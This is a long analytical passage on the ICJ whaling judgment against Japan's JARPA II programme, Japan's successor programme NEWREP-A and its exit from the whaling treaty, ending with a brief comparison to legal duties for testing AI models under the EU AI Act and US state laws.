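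The targets were too low even for a twelve-year period. Japan calculated that it needed 131 whales of each species annually to detect a yearly change of 0.1 years in the age at maturity. It used fin whale data for the humpbacks because there were hardly any humpback data. For the pregnancy rate, it needed 41 to 181 humpbacks and 55 to 107 fin whales. A target of 50 could therefore detect only the steeper changes in the humpback pregnancy rate, and it was too low for both measures in fin whales. The target did meet a recommendation of 20 to 50 samples for DNA analysis, but Japan also planned to collect biopsies from fin whales, and a biopsy provides DNA without killing the whale.

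Japan wrote only that it had decided on 50 whales a year after considering these results. The judges pointed out that Japan had not said whether its scientists were accepting lower accuracy or looking for a larger change. By the textbook formula, a sample of that size could detect a yearly change of about 0.16 years over twelve years, or the original 0.1 years over about sixteen and a half. Japan did not adopt either aim, though either might have been reasonable for a long programme. The Court concluded that JARPA II did not appear designed to produce statistically relevant information on at least one central research item.

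The fleet also could not take a random sample of fin whales, although Japan had itself described random sampling as part of research whaling. Most fin whales live north of the research area, and the ships could handle only the smaller ones. Walløe told the Court that the fin whale part of the programme was "not very well conceived". A larger target would have reduced chance errors but not the error from choosing the wrong animals. If crews take only small whales, they will probably catch too many young ones, and their estimate of the age at maturity may be wrong however many they kill.

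These defects also weakened the case for killing 850 minke whales. Japan had justified that number largely by its plan to model competition between the species and to study the ecosystem. Quick results for minke whales are of limited use in such a model if the results for their competitors arrive six years later or are unreliable. The judges found it hard to see how a review after six years could produce meaningful findings on these objectives, so they doubted that the objectives were a reasonable basis for the minke target.

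Japan could have answered that modellers often combine good data on one species with poor data on another. Its Research Plan cited Mori and Butterworth's model of minke whales, blue whales and krill, and Japan had no plans to kill blue whales. But then Japan would have needed to explain why, if it could model the competing species without killing one of them, it had to kill the others. And if it could wait twelve years for results on fin and humpback whales, it could presumably wait as long for results on minke whales, and kill far fewer of them each year.

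### Twice as many whales as JARPA

Japan's general explanation for the larger sample sizes was that JARPA II had "different and more sophisticated" objectives than JARPA, so the International Court of Justice compared the two programmes.

The objectives of JARPA and JARPA II overlapped considerably. According to the IWC's *Report of the Intersessional Workshop to Review Data and Results* (2008), JARPA originally aimed to estimate biological quantities for managing minke whales and to clarify the role of whales in the Antarctic ecosystem. In 1995 Japan added stock structure and the effects of environmental change, and enlarged the research area. JARPA II covered the same subjects, and Japan told the Court that the two programmes' research items and methods were "basically the same". Japan said this to show that its reasons for lethal sampling in JARPA also applied to JARPA II, but it made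 it harder to explain why the minke target had doubled.

Japan's best argument was that JARPA had aimed to estimate each quantity once, whereas JARPA II aimed to detect changes. Scientists can pool whales from many years to make one estimate, but they need enough whales in each period to detect a trend. The judges replied mainly that the two programmes overlapped in subjects and methods. This does not fully answer Japan's argument, because two programmes can measure the same quantity and still need different sample sizes.

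A better reply is to ask what the extra whales would reveal. JARPA's upper limit in its final season was 440 minke whales. According to Japan's table, a sample of 440 whales a year could detect a fall in the pregnancy rate of about 1.8 percentage points a year over six years, while a sample of 850 could detect a fall of about 1.3 or 1.4. Japan may have had a good reason to want the finer measurement, but to justify killing about 400 more whales every year, it needed to explain what a manager would do differently after learning of the smaller fall.

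The timing made the increase harder to defend. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) had passed Resolution 2003-3, which asked that no further JARPA programmes be considered until the Scientific Committee had reviewed JARPA's results in depth. Japan held its own review meeting in January 2005, but the Committee did not hold its final review until December 2006, when JARPA II was in its second season. Japan said it needed continuous data and that waiting would have meant a year or two without a survey.

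Like Keith, the majority saw a conflict between this emphasis on continuity and the claim of new objectives. They also asked why Japan could not have limited the catch to 440 minke whales during the two-year feasibility study, which would have continued the data series while the Committee finished its review. Instead, the fleet took 853 in the first season. The majority thought this supported the view that Japan had not chosen the sample sizes or the starting date on strictly scientific grounds.

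### Unexplained choices and wrong ones

The Court held that the evidence did not show that the sample sizes were reasonable. It did not hold that Japan should have used a different research period, looked for a larger change or killed a particular number of whales. In paragraph 172 it wrote that it could not say whether one value had scientific advantages over another, and in paragraph 185 that its purpose was not to "second-guess the scientific judgments" of Japan or its scientists. It accepted that poorly explained choices may still have a scientific justification, but it thought the evidence should make clear why Japan's number was reasonable compared with others that would mean killing far fewer whales.

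The Court kept to this distinction in most of its findings, because they concern missing reasons or conflicts within Japan's own plan. For example, the Court did not need a scientific opinion to see that 50 is less than 131, since both numbers come from the same document.

The judges went too far when they wrote that, on Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback samples were "too small to produce statistically useful results". The calculations showed only that 50 whales were too few to detect certain changes in a certain time, and 50 was within Japan's own range of sample sizes for the humpback pregnancy rate. The narrower finding, that the samples could not measure every trend Japan wanted to, was accurate and sufficient.

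The judges also relied on their own view of modelling when they doubted that a six-year review could be meaningful. Judging how soon a model of several species becomes useful takes modelling expertise, and the Court cited no expert on the question. Japan's failure to explain the different periods was a safer ground, because the Court could rely on it without deciding when the model would work.

Yusuf thought the majority went wrong earlier, when it brought in a standard from outside the ICRW without explaining why the treaty's own provisions were inadequate. On this view, the Court should not have used the sample-size calculations to test legality at all, however carefully it avoided choosing between scientific values. But it is hard to judge whether research accounts for the killing without asking how many whales the research needs.

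The passage on age at sexual maturity suggests how much explanation the judges expected. In a few sentences, Japan gave the past rate of change, why it expected a slower rate and why the measurement mattered. The judges did not ask whether 0.1 years was the best figure. If Japan had given similar reasons for the other five research items and explained how it got one target from six results, it would have answered much of their criticism. It would still have had to explain why it set a target of 850 when its best-explained calculation gave 1,288.

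## From design flaws to a breach: how the programme was carried out

By the time of the hearings in 2013, Japan's fleet had hunted for eight seasons under the Research Plan and had met the minke target only in the first. The Court's test covers a programme's implementation as well as its design, so the judges compared the catches with the targets. They focused more on Japan's reaction to the shortfall than on the shortfall itself, because the reaction showed how far the research depended on the targets.

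### What the fleet caught

The International Court of Justice gave the minke catch for five of the eight seasons:

| Season | Minke whales killed | Share of the 850 target |
|---|---|---|
| 2005-06 | 853 | 100% |
| 2006-07 | 505 | 59% |
| 2007-08 | 551 | 65% |
| 2010-11 | 170 | 20% |
| 2012-13 | 103 | 12% |

In the first seven seasons the fleet also killed 18 fin whales, ten of them in the first season. The plan's targets for those years add up to 270. The fleet killed no humpbacks, though the permits from 2007 allowed 50 a year.

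Japan said it had spared the humpbacks because the Commission's chair asked it to. It attributed the low fin whale catch to sabotage and to the limits of its main ship, the *Nisshin Maru*, which could not pull the larger whales on board. It blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a fire on the same ship in 2006-07 and on sabotage by anti-whaling groups, especially the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society. Japan said activists rammed ships and threw bottles of acid in 2008-09. In February 2010 activists boarded another vessel, which then missed the rest of the season while investigators examined it as a crime scene.

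The judges found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some of the minke catches, but could not tell by how much. Japan had not told them how badly the fire damaged the ship or how long the repairs took. Neither sabotage nor the fire explains the catch of 551 minke whales in 2007-08, which was the season after the fire and before the first attack that Japan described.

The Court treated Japan as partly responsible for the ship's limits because Japan had chosen the vessels. After a two-year feasibility study on taking larger whales, Japan still raised the fin whale target to 50. The judges accepted that Japan had spared the humpbacks at the chair's request, but noted that it had not adjusted the programme's objectives or sample sizes afterwards. Greenwood thought Japan deserved more credit for sparing them, but he made the same criticism.

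Australia's simpler explanation for the shortfall in the minke catch was that Japanese consumers were buying less whale meat and the fleet had shortened its seasons to match. Greenwood recorded that demand had fallen and that much of JARPA II's meat remained unsold. The Court did not adopt Australia's explanation and concluded that the shortfall had no single cause.

### The dilemma

Japan's catches fell far short of its target of 850 minke whales a year. Either the smaller catches still gave useful results, in which case the target had been too high, or the research needed 850 whales a year and was failing, in which case Japan should have revised the plan.

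Japan tried to avoid the choice by telling the Court that the research would probably need "several additional years", and that a longer programme or a lower degree of accuracy would make a smaller sample viable. This answer is scientifically respectable, because the shortfall made the results later or less precise, but not worthless. Under the textbook formula for detecting a trend, taking 850 whales a year for six years gives about the same result as taking 450 a year for seven and a half years, or 103 a year for twelve. If the scientists kept to six years and took 450 a year, the smallest yearly change they could detect would be about 37 per cent larger.

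The same arithmetic makes the original target harder to defend. If waiting another eighteen months would have nearly halved the yearly kill, Japan needed to explain why it had not planned to wait from the start. The judges made a similar point without the formula. The target of 850 depended on a six-year period and levels of accuracy that Japan had not explained, so Japan's willingness to relax them gave the judges further reason to doubt the number.

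Japan had warned that a smaller sample might delay the discovery of important changes in the stock, and it could have defended its target by explaining what harm that delay would do. Suppose a manager has to know within six years whether the whales are maturing later, because a quota depends on it. Then 850 might be the right target, and 450 would be a poor substitute but still worth having. Hospitals that plan a drug trial with 850 patients sometimes recruit only 450, and nobody concludes that they inflated the first number. But the hospital's statisticians would work out what the smaller trial can still detect, and they might change its aims. Japan instead issued permits every year with the same targets and objectives.

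Abraham objected that missing the targets in recent years could not show that the programme had stopped being scientific, let alone that it had never been. He was right that the shortfall alone could not show either, but his objection doesn't explain why Japan changed nothing in response.

Bennouna thought the Court's reasoning implied that Japan could have made the programme credible by killing every whale in the plan, which would be an odd result given the judges' interest in non-lethal methods. But a full catch would have removed only one piece of evidence against the target, and the gaps in Japan's calculations would have remained. Japan could also have lowered the target to match its actual catch, without killing more whales.

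The Court connected this with the duty to co-operate, saying that a government whose programme had departed so far from its plan would show co-operation by considering a revised design for the Scientific Committee to review. Greenwood went further and doubted that Japan had fully complied with the duty, because it kept submitting identical permits for a plan it was not carrying out. He still voted with Japan on paragraph 30.

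The catches of fin and humpback whales were a bigger problem, because extending the research does not help if the fleet takes no humpbacks at all. The Research Plan had called for killing all three species to model the competition between them, and Australia described that goal as "illusory". Japan answered that non-lethal data on fin and humpback whales could still improve existing models. The Court replied that, if so, there was "no strict scientific necessity" to use lethal methods for this objective. Greenwood asked why Japan could not use non-lethal methods more widely on minke whales.

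That inference is hasty, because Japan had always maintained that minke whales were harder to study with biopsies and satellite tags. Yusuf quoted its counsel as saying that these methods had worked fairly well on large, slow-moving species such as the humpback. The judges had a stronger argument about the minke target. Japan still justified the target's size mainly by the need to model competition, although the fleet never took a humpback and, after the first season, took at most three fin whales a year. Greenwood found this particularly significant because he thought the increase over JARPA was extremely difficult to justify without the competition model.

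### No end date, two papers and little co-operation

The judges then considered three other aspects of the programme more briefly. The first was that JARPA II had no end date. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem has to continue indefinitely, and that Article VIII(4) calls the "continuous collection and analysis of biological data" indispensable. Australia answered that a programme without an end can never fail, and that Japan had designed it to keep whaling going until the moratorium ended. The Court said only that a "time frame with intermediary targets", as Annex P puts it, would have been more appropriate.

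Judge Abraham saw no reason why research must have a fixed end date to be scientific, and weather stations are an example of scientific work without one. The programme's lack of intermediate targets is a better criticism, because without them a six-year review has little to measure progress against.

The Court found that Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from a programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales. One paper used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither concerned JARPA II's objectives. Japan also listed three symposium presentations and eight papers for the Scientific Committee. Six of the eight were reports on the voyages, one evaluated the feasibility study, and the last was about identifying blue whales from photographs.

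Even so, the Court conceded that the main results should come only after the six-year and twelve-year research periods, and the first six-year phase had ended just two years before the hearings. Counting journal articles also undervalues a programme that supplies data to a committee. Yusuf pointed out that in 2012 the Scientific Committee had recommended using data from both JARPA and JARPA II in population models based on the ages of caught whales. A year later it referred to the programmes' measurements of blubber from killed whales. Australia accepted that the Committee had considered such data but denied that the data had added significant knowledge. The Court's cautious statement that the output "appears limited" seems about right.

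On co-operation, Gales had testified that JARPA II worked "in complete isolation" from other research on the Antarctic ecosystem. Walløe replied that foreign scientists would be reluctant to join for personal and political reasons, because they disagreed about killing whales, but he admitted that JARPA II could work more closely with other Japanese institutes. Japan's examples of co-operation came from JARPA. The judges said they would have expected JARPA II to co-operate more, given its focus on the whole ecosystem. The lack of co-operation is weak evidence about the design, at least for foreign scientists, because Japan could not compel them to take part.

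### How the findings add up

The Court's reasoning in its concluding paragraphs can be set out like this:

1. Killing some whales was not unreasonable for JARPA II's objectives.
2. Japan justified killing far more than in JARPA by new objectives, chiefly ecosystem research and the competition model.
3. The two programmes' objectives overlapped considerably, and the evidence did not show how the differences led to the larger numbers.
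4. The fin and humpback samples were too small by Japan's own calculations, and Japan had not fully explained the minke target.
5. Some evidence suggested that a much smaller sample was possible, that Japan had paid little attention to non-lethal methods, and that funding had influenced the design.
6. The catches differed greatly from the plan, yet Japan changed neither its objectives nor its methods.
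7. The evidence therefore "does not establish" that the design and implementation were reasonable in relation to the objectives.

The judges did not call any single flaw decisive. They also varied in how firmly they stated their conclusion about the sample sizes, writing in paragraph 212 that the evidence "suggests" the targets were larger than reasonable and in paragraph 224 that the targets "are not reasonable". Their formal conclusion, in paragraph 227, goes no further than the last step above.

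The difference affects one of Yusuf's objections, that the majority had called the samples too large without saying what size would be reasonable. That is a fair criticism of paragraph 212, but the formal conclusion depends only on the weaker finding that nobody had justified the sample sizes, provided that it was Japan's job to do so.

The Court could have reached the same result without its findings on the end date, the publications and the co-operation. It probably didn't need the catches either. It held that Japan had broken the moratorium in every year since 2005, but in the 2005-06 season the fleet took 853 minke whales and met its target. Later catches may help to show that this target was unreasonable, but the finding of a breach in 2005 has to be based on the design.

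The Court's conclusion depends much more on the finding about the minke target. Greenwood gave the numbers of whales as the principal reason Japan could not rely on Article VIII. If Japan had properly explained its target of 850 minke whales, the flaws in the other two samples would have concerned only 100 of the 950 whales targeted each year. The judges would then have had to decide whether those flaws invalidated the whole permit.

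Abraham and Bennouna both denied that an accumulation of doubts could prove a breach. This is too strict as a general rule, because several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a programme's design is unreasonable, then makes four findings, each twice as likely if the design is unreasonable as if it is reasonable. If the findings are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. If all four have the same cause, they count as one finding, and the probability is 67 per cent.

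Some of the Court's findings overlap. The problem with the fin whales, for example, appears as a flaw in the sample size, a reason to doubt the minke target and a shortfall in the catch. The case against JARPA II was therefore narrower than the number of findings suggests. But the unexplained minke target and the missing analysis of non-lethal methods are largely separate failures, and neither depends on the fin whales.

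The findings work quite well as a checklist for designing the next programme. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Some of the Main Points in the ICJ Judgment and the Measures* quotes several of them and sets out how Japan responded in its next Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A. But the judgment does not say how many of these faults a programme can have before its permits become invalid. A government that explains its sample sizes and recalculates them when the catch falls short is probably safe, but one that explains them well and skips the analysis of non-lethal methods cannot tell from the judgment whether its permits are valid.

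### From Article VIII to the Schedule

Whaling that falls outside Article VIII does not by itself breach the treaty, so Australia still had to show that Japan had broken the Schedule. Two of the three paragraphs Australia relied on, the moratorium and the sanctuary, mention only commercial whaling. The Court read all three as covering all whaling except research and aboriginal subsistence whaling, so it did not have to decide whether JARPA II was commercial. It thought the drafters had written "commercial" because the word fits nearly every case.

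By issuing the permits, Japan broke the moratorium, which forbids setting a catch limit above zero. The yearly limit of 50 humpbacks was therefore a breach even though the fleet never killed one.

The obvious objection is that the Court disregarded the word "commercial" in the text. Bennouna found no accepted method of treaty interpretation that supported the Court's reading. He argued from the drafting history that even the factory-ship rule, which does not contain the word, concerns only commercial whaling. The rule began as an American proposal for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Panama split the proposal into separate parts for factory ships and land stations, and the Commission adopted only the first.

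Bennouna agreed that the treaty recognises only three kinds of whaling. Nobody called JARPA II subsistence whaling, so it had to be either research or commercial, and ruling out one would establish the other. Bennouna favoured ruling out commercial whaling, because he thought a commercial activity must aim at profit, and the proceeds of JARPA II went to a non-profit research institute. Owada likewise held that defects in a research programme do not turn it into commercial whaling.

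A direct finding on whether JARPA II was commercial would have helped, and some judges in the majority were willing to make one. Judge Bhandari called it a commercial whaling programme (*Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari*, 2014). Greenwood reasoned that if a fleet takes whales with a view to selling the meat, one of its purposes is commercial, even if it loses money. Article VIII(2) makes such sales lawful only for whaling that qualifies as research.

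Greenwood's argument is the better one. Bennouna had already allowed that a commercial activity may fail to make a profit, so the losses do not refute his view. But a museum shop engages in commerce even though its profits pay for the exhibitions, and selling whale meat to fund an institute is commerce too. This argument would have given the majority a narrower basis for its result and kept the ordinary meaning of "commercial". Scientists who gave the whale meat away would then not break the moratorium, however badly they had designed their study. Greenwood did not go that far, because he also believed that the Commission had intended to ban all whaling except for subsistence or genuine research.

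## What the judgment changed in Japan's research whaling

Japan cancelled JARPA II after the judgment, and in the 2014-15 season its ships surveyed the Antarctic without killing whales. But the Court had left Japan free to design a better programme, and expected it to consider the judgment's reasoning before granting new permits. In November 2014 Japan proposed a successor, NEWREP-A, and just over a year later its fleet was hunting minke whales again. In 2019 Japan left the ICRW, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

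### The Commission's new instructions

In September 2014 the International Whaling Commission passed a non-binding resolution on research permits, proposed by New Zealand (Common Dreams, 2014). The *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (International Whaling Commission, 2014), known as Resolution 2014-5, instructed the Scientific Committee to advise on whether a programme's design and implementation, "including sample sizes", are reasonable in relation to its objectives. It also listed the other features from the Court's judgment, from a programme's time frame to its co-ordination with related research.

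Two of the Committee's new questions went further than the judgment. One was whether data from killed whales were likely to improve the conservation and management of whales, although the Court had held that research need not have that aim. The other was whether scientists could achieve the objectives, or "reasonably equivalent objectives", without killing. The Court had rejected a similar argument from New Zealand. A programme could therefore pass the Court's test and still receive an unfavourable report from the Committee.

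The Commission also asked governments not to issue new permits until the Committee had reviewed the programme and the Commission had considered its report. Japan, which had voted against the resolution, did not wait. Doing so would have meant missing a second Antarctic season, because the Commission would not meet again until October 2016.

### A plan that follows the judgment

In the Government of Japan's *Research Plan for New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean*, the final version of November 2015, Japan went through the Court's seven features one by one and explained how NEWREP-A dealt with each:

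| Feature | JARPA II | NEWREP-A |
|---|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Two short paragraphs of reasons | A comparison of ways to determine age, and trials of biopsies, tags and DNA methods |
| Scale | 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year | 333 minke whales a year |
| Choice of sample size | Six research items for minke whales, mostly without reasons for the values chosen | One research item, with a published simulation |
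| Target and actual take | Same targets every year despite large shortfalls | A back-up plan for disruptions; the fleet took 333 whales in each of its four seasons |
| Time frame | No end date | Twelve years, with targets for the first six and a mid-term review |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers by the time of the hearings | A promise to publish more in journals and share data |
| Co-ordination | Little evidence of any | Planned krill surveys with the international body that manages Antarctic marine life |

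NEWREP-A's first main objective was to improve the biological information that scientists would use to apply the Revised Management Procedure, the Commission's formula for catch limits, to Antarctic minke whales. Its second was to build models of the Antarctic ecosystem. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programme, describes these objectives as preparation for future commercial whaling of Antarctic minke whales. The Court had not objected to that aim, provided the research justified the killing.

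The second objective changed the most. In JARPA II, the need to model competition between whale species had been the main justification for the larger minke target. For NEWREP-A, Japan's scientists tried to work out how many whales an ecosystem model would need, but could not because the models were too uncertain. They also found that data on how well minke whales were feeding had little influence on the simulations. They still planned to examine stomach contents, but only from whales killed for the first objective. For fin and humpback whales, they would use sightings, photographs, biopsies and existing data.

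### Where the number 333 came from

Japan derived the target from one quantity, the age at which half of female minke whales are sexually mature. Its scientists first used JARPA and JARPA II data to estimate how this age had changed among whales born between 1980 and 2000. In one part of the research area, it had risen by 0.038 to 0.076 years with each successive year of birth. In another, it seemed to have fallen slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

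They then simulated twelve years of sampling, with 1,000 runs for each case, to see how many whales they would need to detect a rise of 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 years annually. The 0.075 figure was about equal to the highest recent estimate, and 0.1 was the value Japan had chosen for JARPA II, to allow for a slow start. With 50 females a year between the ages of 4 and 13, they would detect a rise of 0.1 more than 90 per cent of the time and a rise of 0.075 almost 80 per cent of the time. Females of those ages had made up 15 per cent of past catches on average, so getting 50 of them would take a catch of about 333 whales a year (50 ÷ 0.15).

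Because Japan published each step, critics can see how much the number of whales needed depends on each one. The share of females aged 4 to 13 had varied between 10 and 19 per cent between seasons. The fleet would need 500 whales at 10 per cent, but only 263 at 19 per cent. IKAN, a Japanese group that campaigns for whales and dolphins, asked why Japan had used only age at maturity, and why it had chosen a change of 0.1 years when other values would have given different totals. Japan had given a reason for choosing 0.1, but had not shown what a manager would do differently after detecting a change of that size.

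To detect the same change, JARPA II's scientists had calculated that they needed 1,288 whales a year over six years. Over twelve years, the textbook formula gives about 160 a year. The new simulation uses a different kind of calculation, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the longer period is more than enough to explain the lower target. Japan had told the Court that it wanted this result quickly, but eight months after losing the case, it proposed to wait twice as long.

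### Testing the alternatives

Japan also did much more to explain why it needed to kill whales. It set four tests for non-lethal methods: whether they could produce the same data, of sufficient quality, in sufficient quantity and at a reasonable cost. It then concentrated on the whales' age, which it considered the hardest information to get from a living whale.

The most promising alternative was to estimate age from DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change as an animal gets older and can be measured in a skin biopsy. In humpback whales the method had an error of about three years, and nobody had yet adapted it to Antarctic minke whales. When Japan's scientists later simulated its use in their population model, they found that the resulting ages were hardly better than no age data for estimating how many young whales join the population. In 2005 Japan had offered no such comparison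 of a method's error with the precision the research required.

The cost test is more doubtful. Japan wrote that a method as accurate as reading ear plugs might still not reduce the kill if it was too expensive. As with JARPA II, the test's result could depend on whether the comparison included income from whale meat.

### What the expert panel found

A panel of ten scientists, led by Debra Palka, reviewed the proposal in Tokyo in February 2015. The Scientific Committee summarised the panel's findings in its June 2015 report, which the Australian government attached to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications' *Answers to questions on notice* (2016). The panel considered both objectives important and agreed that the catches would very probably not harm the stocks, but it concluded that the proposal "did not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling".

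The panel said it lacked the information to decide whether the research required killing whales, because Japan had not estimated how much the new data would improve whale management and had compared lethal and non-lethal methods mostly qualitatively. It made 29 recommendations and thought that scientists could do the necessary analyses with existing samples and new non-lethal fieldwork. It also thought that a gap of two or three years in the catches would not seriously harm the monitoring.

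The panel also thought Japan's assumptions had made the sample size too small, "perhaps considerably". Japan's scientists ran a more complex simulation and estimated a slightly lower chance of detecting the change, but they kept the target at 333. The Scientific Committee noted that they had still left out some sources of variation, so the number was probably too low.

This criticism is awkward for opponents of the hunt, since one remedy would be to kill more whales. Some Committee members instead concluded that, without a valid sample size, Japan had not shown that killing any whales would achieve the objective. That conclusion is consistent with the Court's test, which a programme can fail by killing too few whales or too many.

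The Government of Japan's *Proponents' preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel* objected that the panel seemed to want proof that no conceivable non-lethal method would work, including future ones. Japan proposed to judge non-lethal methods by current knowledge, start killing whales if those methods were inadequate, and keep testing them in the meantime. This was close to what the Court had required, since the judges had rejected a rule that killing must be a last resort.

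Japan's case for starting at once was weaker. Japan argued that it had no reason to wait because it had already shown the need for lethal sampling. Some Committee members added that a delay would make estimates of the numbers of young whales less precise. But Japan had already missed one season, and the panel had said that missing a few more would not matter much.

The Committee could not agree on whether the hunt should begin, but it agreed that NEWREP-A had clearer objectives than JARPA II and that Japan had made substantial progress on several recommendations. It wanted Japan to complete the remaining analyses and planned to review them in 2016.

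### The decision to start

Japan finalised the programme on 27 November 2015, "having completed the additional analyses necessary", according to FPCJ's *Decision on the Implementation of the NEWREP-A* (2015), and the fleet sailed within days.

Japan came to treat fewer of the panel's recommendations as "necessary". It first classified 13 of the 29 as relevant to whether it needed to kill whales and how many, and gave five of those the highest priority. Pastene, Kitakado and Tamura's *Progress report of the work conducted in response to NEWREP-A research recommendations* says the discussions in 2015 showed that only two mattered before the research started. By 2017 Japan had given lower priority to two of the original five. It said it had completed the essential work "to a reasonable level", but the Scientific Committee was still divided on this in 2016.

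Japan carried out the trials it had promised. Pastene and colleagues reported that biopsy attempts succeeded significantly less often than lethal sampling, and that the age marks on minke DNA were less informative than those on humpback DNA. These results are useful, but Japan could have obtained them before it resumed killing whales. It had similarly started JARPA II before the Committee finished reviewing JARPA, which the Court counted against it.

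More than thirty governments, a majority of those at a later Commission meeting, concluded that NEWREP-A was not "for purposes of scientific research", according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Statement on Japan's Southern Ocean programme, NEWREP-A*. They asked Japan to stop killing the whales. Their view deserves some weight, but many had opposed research whaling for years, and they were not acting as a court.

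### Closing the route to the Court

On 6 October 2015, seven weeks before approving the new hunt, Japan made it much harder for another state to bring a second case. States can accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance and exclude certain subjects. Japan excluded disputes about "research on, or conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea", in the wording given by the ILA Reporter's *Whaling Case Revisited* (2015).

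The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan explained the change by citing the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) notes that the change left such disputes to that convention's own procedures. The explanation is plausible up to a point, because the convention covers whales and provides for tribunals. But those tribunals decide disputes about the law of the sea, so Australia could not simply have asked one to apply Article VIII of the ICRW again. It would have had to argue that Japan was breaching a more general duty to co-operate in conserving whales.

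Australia and New Zealand had already tried this route over Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. In 2000 an arbitral tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction because of a clause in a separate tuna treaty. The ICRW has no such clause, so a whaling case might have gone further, but the outcome would have been uncertain.

IKAN argued that Japan changed its declaration because it recognised that NEWREP-A might be unlawful. The timing suggests that Japan wanted to avoid a second case, but not necessarily because it expected to lose. A government may think its programme is lawful and still not want to defend it for four years. At about the same time, Japan's Permanent Mission to the United Nations was urging more states to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

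### The North Pacific and the return to commercial whaling

Japan had a second research programme in the North Pacific, JARPN II, which Australia had not challenged. Japan reduced the programme's catch targets in response to the judgment but did not end the hunt. In 2017 it replaced JARPN II with NEWREP-NP, a twelve-year programme with yearly targets of 170 minke and 134 sei whales.

In October 2018 a committee of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, found that Japan was breaking the convention's rules by landing sei whales from the high seas, because it used the meat commercially. Meat sales were central to this finding, though the International Court of Justice had treated them as secondary. Japan agreed to suspend that part of its whaling.

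A month earlier, the Whaling Commission had voted by 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal that would have made commercial catch limits possible again. On 26 December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the ICRW. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling began the next day in Japan's territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, the waters within about 200 nautical miles of its coast. Japan was no longer bound by the moratorium but had also lost the research exemption, and it stopped killing whales in the Antarctic.

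Japan remains outside the ICRW and sets its own catch limits for minke, Bryde's, sei and fin whales. Its whalers took 294 whales in 2023, fewer than half the two research programmes' combined target of 637 a year. In 2024 Japan added fin whales, with a limit of about 60 a year, and introduced a new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, which can haul whales too large for the *Nisshin Maru*. Japanese scientists still survey whales in the Antarctic, but without killing them.

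### Compliance on paper

On a favourable reading, the Court's test made Japan justify its research properly and kill fewer whales. This reading explains why Japan dropped the fin and humpback targets, set an end date, published its calculation and compared ear plugs with DNA.

Not all of these changes came from the judgment, though. In February 2014, a month before it, an expert workshop had reviewed JARPA II and recommended a back-up plan and better krill data, both of which appear in NEWREP-A. The catch also fell less than the target did. The minke target dropped by 61 per cent, but under JARPA II the fleet had killed only about 450 a year on average, and 103 in 2012-13. Each year under NEWREP-A, it killed more whales than it had in some seasons before the judgment.

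The less favourable reading is that Japan learned to write a better plan for the same activity and then put that activity outside the Court's jurisdiction. This fits the change to its declaration, the shrinking list of essential recommendations and the decision to hunt before the Committee had finished. The strongest evidence is that the target of 333 in the November 2014 proposal was unchanged a year later, after the panel, the Committee and Japan's own new simulation had all given reasons to reconsider it. One would expect that number to have changed if Japan had been willing to let the review change the programme.

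But this reading does not explain the withdrawal well. By 2018 Japan had already closed the main route to the Court, and its fleet was meeting the target every year. Japan also gave up the Antarctic hunt that NEWREP-A was designed to continue when it left the ICRW. The defeat of its proposal for commercial quotas is a more direct explanation, and weak demand for whale meat made a costly Antarctic fleet harder to defend. The judgment may have added to Japan's frustration with the Commission, but we cannot tell how much from the sequence of events.

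Much of what the Court found missing was an explanation, so "compliance on paper" is also a milder criticism than it sounds. Once Japan published the 333 calculation, its critics could find the variation it had left out, which they could not have done with most of JARPA II's figures. The published reasoning improved the scientific argument but did not change the number of whales killed.

If a second case had reached the Court, Japan would probably have done better on the choice of lethal methods, the time frame and the explanation of its sample size. Its weakest points would have been the unfinished analyses and the evidence that 333 whales were too few. To assess that evidence, the judges would have had to decide how much the missing variation mattered. They had avoided that kind of dispute between statisticians in 2014, when the plan was easier to reject because it gave no reasons.

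## Which AI testing duties a tribunal could review

Australia could bring its case because Japan owed a duty under a treaty, Australia belonged to the same treaty, and both countries had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. A claim about how a company tests its AI models needs equivalents of all three. As of early December 2026, five texts deal with such tests, and only the European ones require the testing to be adequate:

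| Text | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate testing | European Commission | The Commission decides; the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Adequate testing, in more detail, and following one's own framework | The Commission, through Article 55 | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Following one's own published framework; disclosure | California Attorney General | California state courts |
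| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Following one's own published framework; disclosure | A state financial regulator and the New York Attorney General | New York state courts |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and an outside audit, both voluntary | Nobody | No court |

In December 2026, the news site Transformer described three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, but none is law.

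### The European duty to test well

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires the developer to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

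A developer cannot meet this external standard by choosing modest objectives, because the Commission can compare the developer's tests with the best available methods. Australia wanted a similar rule for whaling, but the judges refused to read one into the ICRW.

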